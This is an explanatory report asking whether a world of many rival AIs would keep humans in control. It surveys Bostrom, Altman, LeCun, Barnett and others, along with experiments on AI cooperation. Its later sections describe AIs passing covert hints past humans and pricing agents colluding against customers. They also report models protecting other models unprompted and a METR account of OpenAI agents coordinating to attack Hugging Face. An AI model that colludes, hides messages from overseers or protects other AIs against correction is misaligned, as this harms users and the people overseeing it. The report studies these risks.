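# Multipolar AI outcomes and human control: does the first imply the second?

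## What do "multipolar" and "safe" mean, and what would link them?

A multipolar AI outcome is a world with several powerful AI systems, or several actors equipped with AI, none of which can impose its will on all the others. In a unipolar outcome, one AI, or one actor with AI, can decide the most important matters alone. Much of the worry about AI is about a unipolar outcome in which one system pulls far ahead of everyone else and takes over. The absence of a single dominant AI does not establish that humans will stay in charge of their own affairs, though people who doubt that one system will take over often conclude that they will, and may be right.

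### Where the terms come from

The usual reference for "multipolar" is chapter 11 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses "multipolar scenarios". *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, summarizes the term as "a situation where no single agent takes over the world". Such a world may arise by itself or because somebody aims for it as a safety measure. It is harder to analyze than a world with one dominant agent, because a forecaster has to work out how the agents interact. Bostrom expected wages in a multipolar world to fall to about the price of the machines that could replace workers, while owners of capital grew rich.

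Bostrom (2005) had already named the unipolar case a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton can be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. It can also contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own aims, much as a liberal democracy does.

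Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that human civilization has always been multipolar, even during America's "unipolar moment" after the Cold War, because other nations and corporations kept enough power to check the US government. By that standard, a singleton would need more dominance than any government has ever had, so "no single AI dominates" is quite a modest claim.

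### Four things "safe" can mean

Somebody who expects people to be safe in a world of many AIs might mean any of the following:

- people survive
- people live comfortably
- people own most of the wealth
- people control the major decisions

A person can have each of these without the next. A prisoner in a labor camp survives, but not in comfort. A retired cleaner in a good public nursing home is comfortable but owns almost nothing. A ten-year-old heiress may own a shipping company while her trustees make all its decisions. People can also have a later item without an earlier one. For example, a poor majority with votes can steer a country whose wealth mostly belongs to other people.

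Human control means people's continuing ability to steer major decisions and reverse them. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of that ability, whether or not people survive, prosper or are content.

Control is also the hardest of the four to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss its loss at length rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this account, control always belongs to a particular person or group and applies at a particular level. A government that lets an AI schedule its trains has given up control of the timetable but kept control of transport policy, provided that it can take the scheduling back. Anyone who claims that humans remain in control should specify which humans, because a world where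 a few hundred executives steer everything through their AIs is in one sense under human control, though most people would not find that reassuring.

Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption would end human control by itself. So the fact that no AI has taken charge does not imply that people are still in control.

### Two separate questions

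How many powerful AIs exist is one question, and whether humans control the major decisions is another. All four combinations of answers are possible:

| | Humans control major decisions | Humans do not |
|---|---|---|
| **One dominant AI or actor** | An elected world government runs the strongest AI. Voters can replace the government and change the AI's instructions. | A superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart pursues its own goals, perhaps while it keeps people fed and entertained. |
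| **Several, none dominant** | Rival firms and states own competing AIs. Legislatures can regulate them and owners can switch them off. | AI-run companies, banks and ministries compete. None can dictate to the rest, and no voter or parliament can change the direction of the whole. |

Bostrom explicitly allows for the elected world government, in which the inhabitants of a singleton, or their representatives, could decide its goals. So human control does not require a multipolar world. Anyone who infers "humans in control" from "many AIs" has to show that the case of the competing AI-run ministries is unlikely, and evidence against a takeover by one machine does not show that.

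Bales assumes "A Multipolar, Human-Driven World", in which no single actor dominates and humans and human institutions hold the power. He has to assume human power separately because multipolarity does not guarantee it. He also assumes that change stays slow enough for people to follow and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. Even so, he finds it plausible that AI's various harms (disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, lower wages and others) could compound one another until they destroyed humanity's long-term potential. He claims only that the scenario deserves investigation, and he deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help, so his paper gives no reason to think such a catastrophe probable. It does suggest that a multipolar world could be unsafe in the most basic sense, by threatening human survival as well as human control.

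Still, many AIs might make human control more likely without guaranteeing it. Bostrom lists several ways in which a divided world limits the damage from a bad government. Rivals may overtake a state with a ruinous economic system, or invade it. Its people may emigrate, and better technology may spread from abroad. A divided world has a real advantage here, because a bad singleton has no other states outside it to provide these remedies. But Bostrom's remedies come from a world of human states, where the rival that overtakes a failing state is also a human society. They don't show whether rivalry among AIs would correct mistakes in humans' favor.

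### The inference, and what it leaves out

Written out, the inference is very short:

> No single AI dominates, so humans remain in control.

To get from the first half to the second, it needs at least four more premises:

1. Rival AIs will not act together against humans.
2. Competition will not itself push humans out.
3. Humans keep something that the powerful need.
4. Failing that, law and property protect them.

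If rival AIs joined forces, humans would in effect face one opponent, however many systems it contained.

The premise about competition covers a failure that nobody plans. Suppose each company hands its decisions to AI because its competitors already have, and slow human managers would bankrupt it. No one chose the overall result or can reverse it alone. Bostrom named arms races and evolutionary pressures toward terrible outcomes as coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, which was one of his reasons for taking singletons seriously. If he is right, the absence of a dominant AI removes one possible remedy for this kind of failure.

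The third premise is about leverage, which people have now because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. People can extract concessions by threatening to withhold what they provide. In an AI economy, governments and firms might need much less from them. The fallback is law and property rights. Perhaps people with nothing to offer would keep their shares, houses and votes because they are legally entitled to them.

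The premises about joint action and about competition must both hold, but either leverage or law might be enough without the other. Relying on law alone is weaker than it looks, because property law protects what people own, and the heiress example shows that someone can own wealth without having control. An optimist who relies on law has to explain how wealth would give people a say in decisions, or accept one of the lesser meanings of "safe".

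The word "remain" also implies that humans are in control now. Chin and colleagues cite an author who denies that humanity ever had control to lose, but an optimist can reasonably reply that the influence humans have now is what is worth keeping.

These premises tend to go unstated because people learned the inference in a world of contests between human-run states, where it works fairly well. People staff every side of those contests, so the powerful need them, and competition cannot push out humans as a group.

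### How many AIs is a million copies?

Even "no single AI dominates" is ambiguous, because AIs are hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented story set in 2030. A user accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up the home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's models and a batch of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's home because the network there has been piggybacking on a defense contractor's. It is unclear whether the original agent and its copies are one AI or eighteen.

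AIs can't be counted by the hardware they run on. An AI has no body, and a single conversation may move between chips in different parts of the world. Copies that start out identical then have separate tasks and memories. Arbel and colleagues point out that a cluster of such systems may share goals, have competing goals, or have a mix of both.

There are two ways to identify AIs. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI to the human responsible for it, while "thick" identity picks out stable units with coherent goals of their own. The two can give very different counts. Suppose a million copies of one model are hired out to a million customers who want incompatible things. Counting by customer gives a million agents. But if training has left every copy with the same underlying goal, and the copies act on it, counting by goal gives one. If the developer can retrain or shut down all the copies,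 the developer is arguably the pole, with the copies as its tools.

The choice between counting by goals and counting by company matters more under Bostrom's definition. In his 2005 note, a singleton could form by convergence: if all sufficiently advanced individuals came to hold fundamentally the same values, those individuals and their values would together count as one agency. AIs with a lasting common purpose would therefore not be a multipolar world, so much of the premise about joint action follows from the definition if we count by goals. But then nobody can tell whether the world is multipolar by looking at a list of AI companies. Counting by company makes the answer easy to observe, but leaves open whether the companies' systems would act together. Someone who infers many independent wills from the existence of many companies has switched from counting companies to counting goals.

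Arbel and colleagues propose a legal fix, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge of such a corporation would want to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Corporations that chose badly would run out of resources. Courts could then count corporations. Nobody has yet tested at scale whether AIs would respond to these incentives as predicted.

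### The field in 2026

The frontier is crowded when counted by model. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to Epoch's figures, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

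That count dates from July 2026, and the lead has changed since. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee* page, a list of that researcher's work, gives September scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering. The 17 changes probably overstate the turnover a little, because the scores have wide margins of error and some of the changes appear to have been from one OpenAI model to the next.

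The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found that they trailed by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. The gap is six months under a stricter test of catching up. Epoch warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best systems.

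More recent figures cover only particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for an open model released in June, compared with six to ten months for earlier ones.

Other ways of counting give fewer poles. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. The field is even narrower when counted by hardware, which even freely downloadable software needs to run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reported in April 2026 that five hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

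## Who argues from many AIs to human control?

Plenty of people have argued that many powerful AIs would be safer than one, but far fewer have argued that having many is enough to keep humans in control. Some writers accused of making the second argument expect humans to lose control.

The full argument needs premises about joint action, competition, and leverage or law, but advocates of many AIs mostly discuss how to contain a bad AI or a bad owner.

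### OpenAI's founders

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The wording at launch was slightly more cautious. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both reproduce it with "as is possible safely" in place of "as possible". Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander, the plan's best-known early critic, was already quoting the version without "safely".

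Alexander also quoted an interview in which Musk and Altman explained the idea to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk said that "probably many is good", especially if each AI was tied to some individual's will. Levy asked whether this would empower "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected a great many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

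This is a reasonable argument about villains. If AIs do what their owners want, and most owners are decent, most AIs will oppose the villain and not humanity. So Altman supplies a version of the premise about joint action, but he only hints at the inference from many AIs to human control. He doesn't discuss competition or what people could bargain with, and he assumes that each AI carries out some person's will. On that assumption, people control the AIs from the start, and the number of AIs only affects *which* people have control.

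Musk has since become much gloomier about humans keeping control. According to CEO Interviews' *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to no longer be in control in ten. He also predicted an age of abundance and proposed that rival AI labs review each other's frontier models. Whatever he believed in 2015, he evidently doesn't think having rival labs will keep humans in control.

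### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) compares OpenAI's plan to an imaginary scheme from the 1920s. Elites who fear that one nation will monopolize the atom bomb invent a version that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, and they send the instructions to every household. This prevents a monopoly, but a small mistake in assembly can destroy a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

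Alexander had two worries about AI. One was a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from feeble to vastly superhuman in about a month, leaving hardly any time in which everyone could own a useful AI. The other was that powerful AIs might be very hard to control, in which case it was a mistake to ask who would "use" them. To show that the least careful person decides when an AI is switched on if everyone publishes their work, he imagined a careful Dr. Good, who tests a system for years, and a Dr. Amoral, who downloads Dr. Good's published work and switches it on.

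Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, made much the same point in a passage reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He thought that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant only that everyone should benefit. That is a much smaller promise than giving everyone an AI, because people can benefit from a technology without having any say over it.

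In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that more openness would mostly do good in the short term, but that its longer-term effects were complicated. A tighter race makes a monopoly less likely, though it may also make it harder to stop efficient but undesirable AIs from outcompeting better ones. Altman's argument about villains leaves out this danger.

### Later advocates of many AIs

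Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, comes closest to making the inference outright. He offers a choice between two safe futures. In one, the most trustworthy people build a single overwhelmingly powerful AI. In the other, nearly everyone has access to powerful AIs, and this wide access makes the world secure through checks and balances and the resilience of decentralized systems. Naam thinks history supports the second option, because plural societies have done the most for their people's freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a single dominant AI.

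He expects accidents, misuse and unintended side effects in the plural world. But mutual checking is the only needed premise he supplies, and his evidence for it comes from societies of humans who needed one another's work. His options don't include a plural world run by AIs. He may well be right that a plural world is better than a singleton, but it could be better without humans being in control of it.

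*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that invites readers to apply for grants from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, is more careful. It warns that a single controller could fix values permanently, that competition for that position could be ruthless, and that rivals might attack pre-emptively when they see somebody about to win. It also lists the dangers of a multipolar world: widespread access to weapons, constant takeover attempts, and situations in which pursuing self-interest leaves everyone worse off. The essay explicitly does not try to show that multipolar worlds are necessarily better.

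It also raises the question of how to prevent AI agents from outcompeting and gradually disempowering humans, which most advocates skip. It suggests building specialized research tools that work alongside human scientists. Personal AIs could also help people make binding agreements and so escape the traps. Both are proposals for making the missing premises true. They would be unnecessary if plurality guaranteed human control, so the paper does not infer human control from plurality.

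It is also absent from Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (July 2026), by Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety. Barak fears two kinds of concentrated power. A few companies or governments might be the only ones able to afford the largest systems, and might capture all the value that these produce. Alternatively, people might hand control to the AI itself, because the economic or military advantages are too tempting. He calls even a kind AI ruler a dictator. His example is a suggestion by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AIs might one day decide how to distribute resources among humans. (Amodei was very unsure about this, as Barak acknowledges.)

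Barak concludes that if we want a human-centered and decentralized future, no one entity should be in charge. This makes plurality a requirement for human control, but the inference at issue is that plurality is enough to ensure it. Barak's claim could be true even if that inference failed.

To the objection that markets will drive people to cede control to AIs, Barak answers that the economy is ultimately about what humans value, and that people value some things, such as gold, because other people do. What counts as economic success may therefore change along with human tastes. This answer seems too quick, because a company could hand every decision to AI and still sell only what people want to buy. Customers would influence what it made, but people might be unable to reverse the handover. Barak's appeal to institutions is a better answer. He argues that legislators can choose to give up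 some efficiency for the sake of autonomy, and he wants the technology designed from the start so that AI's power is spread out. He presents this as a plan and doesn't suggest that it will happen by itself.

### Critics of the takeover story

Other authors doubt that AI is an existential risk. Some of them describe the risk as a takeover by a single machine, explain why they don't believe that will happen, and treat the question as largely settled.

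The economist Tyler Cowen may be someone who makes this argument. In a December 2022 talk excerpted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023), he described the worry as an AGI that might "pulp us into paperclips or destroy us or have its way with the world". The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into them. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says such stories have never convinced him.

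But Cowen's longer argument does not rely on there being many AIs. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he recommends "radical agnosticism". He says nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would do, so each specific scenario is unlikely. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent world, so people who keep arguing about the distant future become more and more pessimistic. On slowing down, he thinks the long period of American dominance and modest technological change is ending anyway, so things cannot stay as they are.

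Cowen supplies none of the four premises, and he would struggle to use them because "humans remain in control" is itself a specific scenario about the distant future, which a radical agnostic should also find unlikely. He also doesn't advocate a multipolar world in the geopolitical sense, since one of his reasons for going ahead with AI is that it might prolong American hegemony. He does praise America's "decentralized society", but for its ability to commit to radical change, which he expects to disrupt most people's lives.

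Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from "nobody knows" to "it'll be fine". This is slightly unfair, because Cowen also argues that there is no safe alternative. But Cowen does say that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which is a rather confident forecast for someone who thinks the outcome is unknown. They disagree about what follows from uncertainty, and neither argues in this exchange that having many AIs would keep humans in control.

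Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, came much closer to this argument in an interview with TIME in January 2024. Asked why he had called the idea of existential risk from AI "preposterous", he said that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He argued that humans evolved that desire because they live in hierarchies, and that orangutans lack it because they are not social. He said AIs would be "subservient to us" because people would set their goals. If somebody did build an AI that wanted to dominate, he said, smarter, good AIs would take it down, much as police or armies do.

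The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun pointed out that Americans can buy guns anywhere and that the police still have a legal monopoly on force. He added that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI, so he considered his own example of widely spread force dangerous.

LeCun's good AIs supply part of the premise about joint action, provided that they are smarter than the bad ones and stay that way. But his argument depends mostly on subservience. If AIs reliably obey, a single AI would also leave its owner in control, and having many of them protects people from bad owners, much as Altman argued. LeCun says nothing about competition between firms whose obedient AIs take over more and more of the decisions. So he hints at the inference, and he partly treats a rebuttal of the takeover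 story as a rebuttal of the risk. He told TIME that the "preposterous scenario" is one in which somebody turns on a gigantic computer and it takes over the world the next minute. In an earlier comment preserved by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, he said that "Terminator style" robots would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like a car with a thousand-horsepower engine, no brakes and no off switch. Competent engineering may prevent those mistakes, but it wouldn't obviously prevent a loss of control in which every machine worked as designed.

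LeCun wants many AIs for different reasons. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that restricting access to AI would let a few companies control what everyone reads and hears. In his speech at UN Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he makes the same case on cultural and democratic grounds. He proposes that countries and institutions jointly train one open model without handing over their data, and that each then adapts it for its own people. This would give people a wide choice of assistants, though there might be fewer AIs than countries if we count AIs by their underlying goals. LeCun also expects human-level AI to take much longer than two or three years. His plan is about who controls information in the meantime, and has little bearing on who would govern once AI could do all paid work.

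The investor Marc Andreessen doesn't rely on there being many AIs to conclude that people control AI. In *AI Will Save the World* (2023), he says that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", and contrasts this with killer robots that "spring to life". He asserts human control as a fact about technology, whereas LeCun and Altman at least give some account of how good AIs would protect it.

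Skeptics can reject the takeover story without arguing that having many AIs would keep humans in control. Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarizes the views of one such skeptic, the researcher Ben Garfinkel. He points out that the classic scenarios often involve massive jumps in a single system's capabilities, and he doubts that we should expect such jumps. He concludes that the arguments are weaker evidence than people suppose, which leaves open whether humans could lose control in some other way.

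### Do worried authors concede the point?

Garfinkel's observation suggests that some people who fear AI may have made the skeptics' mistake in reverse. If their whole case depends on one AI pulling far ahead, they might seem to concede that a world of many AIs would be fine.

There is no clear example so far, though Alexander's essay comes closest. He writes that if AI progresses slowly, there will probably be many AIs of roughly equal ability, and people will be able to adjust them until they work well with us. The remaining worry would be who controls them, and he grants that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense in that case. But he doesn't expect this to happen. The version of the essay published by the Future of Life Institute is more direct about this than the one on his blog. In it, Alexander (2015) says he thinks AI will become superhuman very quickly, and in a way that is very difficult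 to control without preparation.

In Alexander's account, slow progress lets several developers keep up with one another and, separately, gives them time to test and correct their systems. Many AIs and human control would then tend to appear together without either causing the other. Even for the slow case, he does not say that having many AIs would put people in control. The presence of many developers at the frontier in 2026 is evidence only that they can keep up with one another. If several labs were about equally advanced but none could reliably correct its systems, his reason for optimism would be gone.

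He doesn't think that competition is harmless, either. He ends the essay by saying he fears that developers are already racing so hard that they must sacrifice everything else to avoid being overtaken, and that humanity may blunder into extinction because it is so bad at cooperating. His concession is best read as covering one danger, a sudden jump to uncontrollable AI. Sutskever's passage is similar, because he says what follows if a hard takeoff occurs, which doesn't imply that there are no other dangers.

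Much of the singleton debate goes back to Bostrom, but he does not make the mistake of inferring human control from the existence of many AIs. He devoted a chapter to multipolar worlds and expected human wages in them to collapse.

### People wrongly accused

In an online exchange, the researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel described the view that AI will matter a great deal economically but people will remain dominant, because AIs will trade with humans and respect the existing legal system. He attributed this view to Cowen, to Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, and to the economist Robin Hanson.

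He also gave an argument against it. Trade and specialization matter when many individuals have different skills that they can't easily pass on. AIs can copy themselves and merge what they have learned, so they may have little reason to specialize, and power may become highly centralized. If this argument is right, a world of many AIs might not last.

Barnett replied that this summarized his view quite poorly. He thinks biological humans are very unlikely to remain dominant by almost any measure. He expects artificial minds and humans who have upgraded their cognition to end up with most of the wealth, political influence and social power. Ordinary humans would become economically obsolete, but peacefully, with time to secure a comfortable retirement or to join the AIs by uploading their minds. He also expects the law to change fundamentally to accommodate the new minds, so he does not picture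 AIs fitting neatly into institutions that humans run forever.

Gietelink Oldenziel then asked what trade would mean if people had retired. Barnett said retired people trade their property and government benefits, instead of their labor, for goods and services. Asked how many separate AIs there would be, he said it depended on how one counts, as with ants and ant colonies.

So Barnett believes roughly the opposite of what he was accused of. He expects people who don't upgrade themselves to survive in comfort but without control. In this report's terms that is disempowerment, although Barnett is fairly relaxed about it. He is confident that it will be peaceful largely because of law and trade, and his separate work on wages gives him no reason to think that human labor will hold its value. He is arguing against people who predict a massacre, and he could refute them without showing that humans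 would still be in charge.

Hanson has argued for years that no single AI project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world, but he doesn't conclude that ordinary humans would be in control. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains, which can be copied and run much faster than the originals. The ems compete with one another and do nearly all the work. Ordinary humans live at the margins of this economy, mostly as retirees with investments.

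Hanson's future could count as human control in one sense, since every em starts as a copy of some person's brain and inherits that person's memories and personality. Somebody who regards ems as people might say that people are still in charge. But that would not give biological humans a vote on how the em cities were run.

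## Would rival AIs protect humans from one another?

Altman and LeCun both expect good AIs to contain bad ones, much as police forces contain criminals. This only works if the AIs' rivalry extends to how humans are treated. They might instead make a deal at humans' expense, or compete fiercely without protecting the people caught between them.

### The hope that rivals will check each other

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of its book *Gaming the Future*, takes the US Constitution as a model for a world of many AIs. James Madison and his colleagues did not expect officials to be angels. They gave each office as little power as it needed, set the offices against one another, and accepted slower government as a result. They mainly wanted to avoid tyranny, a more modest aim than perfect government.

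The Foresight Institute recommends the same approach to AI. If every AI is a small player among many, each has a reason to uphold rules against force, because those rules let it trade with all the others. Its goals then matter much less, since even an AI strongly driven to acquire resources is harmless as long as it can only get them through voluntary exchange. But this requires every player to stay much smaller than the rest of the world combined.

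A related argument goes back to Adam Smith. A baker sells good bread because he wants money and would otherwise lose his customers to the bakery next door. A market of selfish people can therefore serve the public better than any one of them would with a monopoly. Some optimists expect the same from AI-run companies. If the AI running a bakery chain tried to seize the world's flour, it would be opposed by every other company that uses flour and by police forces with their own AIs, and it would lose customers to competitors that stuck to baking. On this view, an AI's motives need not matter any more than the baker's do.

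But markets discipline sellers on what buyers can judge, and bread is easy to judge. Suppose two AI advisers agree about everything people can verify within three months but disagree about what a policy will do in five years. People can't tell from the advisers' track records which one to trust, and by the time they find out, it may be too late to reverse the policy.

Collusion tends to become harder as the parties become more numerous, more diverse and more opposed to one another, and it is easiest among a few similar parties. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the researcher Eric Drexler criticizes pessimists who worry about AIs colluding. He says they usually just assume that AIs will collude, and picture a contest between "us" and "them" with all the clever machines on one side.

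Drexler is right that the claim that AIs would collude needs an argument. But he is discussing groups of AIs that somebody has chosen to make collusion unlikely. Nobody chooses the whole world's AIs that way, so they may turn out to be few and similar, which would make collusion easier.

### Deals that humans can't join

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone, imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that they cooperate with one another but not with humans.

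His reasoning depends on commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Humans get around such problems with contracts, courts and reputations. These are slow and unreliable, partly because nobody can directly check whether another person's promise is sincere.

AIs may be able to cooperate by verifying each other's commitments. The Foresight Institute describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on agents that can read each other's source code. Such an agent might follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that you will cooperate with me". An agent that plans to cheat can't exploit this rule, because there is no valid proof that it will cooperate. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples could agree to split the universe if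 each could verify the other's commitment. He expects a group of sufficiently intelligent agents to be able to act as one, even if people have set them against each other. Humans can't take part in such agreements because they can't reliably predict what a superintelligence will do by reading its code.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add two more routes in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AIs that find each other hard to understand could redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly supervise the building of a new AI that they all trust to represent them. An AI could invite humans to join such a project, but the humans could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

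It would be a mistake to apply all this to AIs that are only about as clever as people. Today's models are neural networks, and nobody can determine their goals by inspecting the numbers inside them. An AI that receives a rival's code also has to check that the rival is running it. Mutual inspection may therefore come late, or not work very well. But AIs would not need perfect trust to exclude humans, just as governments make treaties without being certain of each other's intentions.

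AIs may also be able to talk in front of people without being understood. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI negative inside information about Microsoft and told it to keep the information secret. When somebody asked whether to invest, the AI answered with a remark about clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint and changed its investment advice. The institute concedes that AIs might cooperate better than humans do. This is a large concession because the institute advocates checks and balances, and Madison's system would fail if its branches could easily collude.

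People could respond by sending their own AI to the negotiations. This is a good answer if the AI has intent alignment, meaning that it is trying to do what they want. But people would need to know that it does, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't judge an AI's sincerity. If people could, they would have a representative in the negotiations, however many other AIs there were.

How much these arguments matter depends on how different the AIs are. "Rivals" could be copies of one model working for different owners, models from competing companies with much the same training, or systems whose goals truly conflict.

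### Copies of one model

Copies of an AI are not automatically allies, since two copies of a chess program will both try to win if they play each other. But copies that share an underlying goal, and act on it, have no reason to fight. Drexler's point about diversity is no reassurance in the case of such copies. They also have little need for Yudkowsky's proofs, since each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself.

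Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, make this precise. They define similarity as the chance that, if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. Suppose both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim gets 0. If both are cooperating and one switches to defecting, it gets 3 points if the other keeps cooperating and 1 if the other defects too. With similarity *p*, its expected score is 3(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 3 − 2*p*, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating whenever *p* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues prove that exact copies who reason this way will settle on whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

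They also tried nine language models on a single round of the dilemma, with ten attempts per setting. When nobody mentioned similarity, eight defected essentially every time, and the older GPT-4o chose more or less at random. When the researchers told the models that they were 100 percent similar to the other player, six always cooperated. Those six switched to full cooperation at a reported similarity of between 60 and 80 percent.

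GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score because it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of attempts at a score of 80 percent, but never at higher scores. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

So the models could cooperate with other AI models, but they didn't do so by default. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by letting the others contribute. But models may be becoming more cooperative. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models were more in favor of treating their own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do.

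Pricing experiments come closer to the worry about humans because they include a third party who can lose. Each AI sets prices for one seller, with instructions to maximize that seller's profit. If the AIs keep prices above the competitive level, customers pay more.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such markets with agents built on DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to care about long-run profit raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase was 10 percent when one of the two cared only about the short run, and 7 percent when one had less data about its rival's past prices. With three long-run agents the increase was 36 percent, with four it was 11 percent, and with five it was 3 percent.

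This is good evidence for Drexler's view. Different aims and larger numbers of agents mostly broke up the collusion, even though every agent used the same kind of model. The exception was that customers did worse with three sellers than with two. However, the agents had different instructions, and copies with a shared goal of their own might behave very differently.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research organization METR, describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation worked together to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents all came from one developer, so the incident provides little evidence about how rival AIs would behave.

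### Different models with similar training

Rival companies train their models on overlapping data, and the models are more alike than the rivalry suggests. Kundu and colleagues cite studies that found striking similarities between different companies' models in their creativity, errors and strategic decisions. In their own experiments, models consistently rated other models' reasoning as very similar to their own.

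One attractive argument for having many AIs works only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each AI has roughly human values, plus some random mistakes. If a huge number of them bargained as equals, the mistakes would largely cancel out, and their combined goals would be close to what humans want. But if every company's training produces the same mistake, adding more companies does not reduce it.

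Models from different developers can also protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, sometimes acted to protect another model without being given that goal.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether mixing companies' models prevents collusion. Lee used the cheapest models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. Four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and he ran each combination of models 20 times. The table shows the average share of a perfect cartel's extra profit that the sellers captured, where 0 is the competitive level. All four sellers used the same model in the diagonal cells, and two sellers used each model in the other cells.

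| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 72% | 92% | 73% | 35% |
| **Claude** | | 79% | 33% | −4% |
| **DeepSeek** | | | 24% | −11% |
| **GPT** | | | | −15% |

Gemini and Claude sellers made more from their customers when they shared a market than when either model had a market to itself. In the market with one seller from each of the four models, however, sellers captured just 2 percent, and customers got nearly all the benefit of competition. Mixed markets averaged 31 percent and same-model markets 40 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for particular pairs are also uncertain once Lee corrects for the number of tests he ran, though the result for the four-way mix holds up better.

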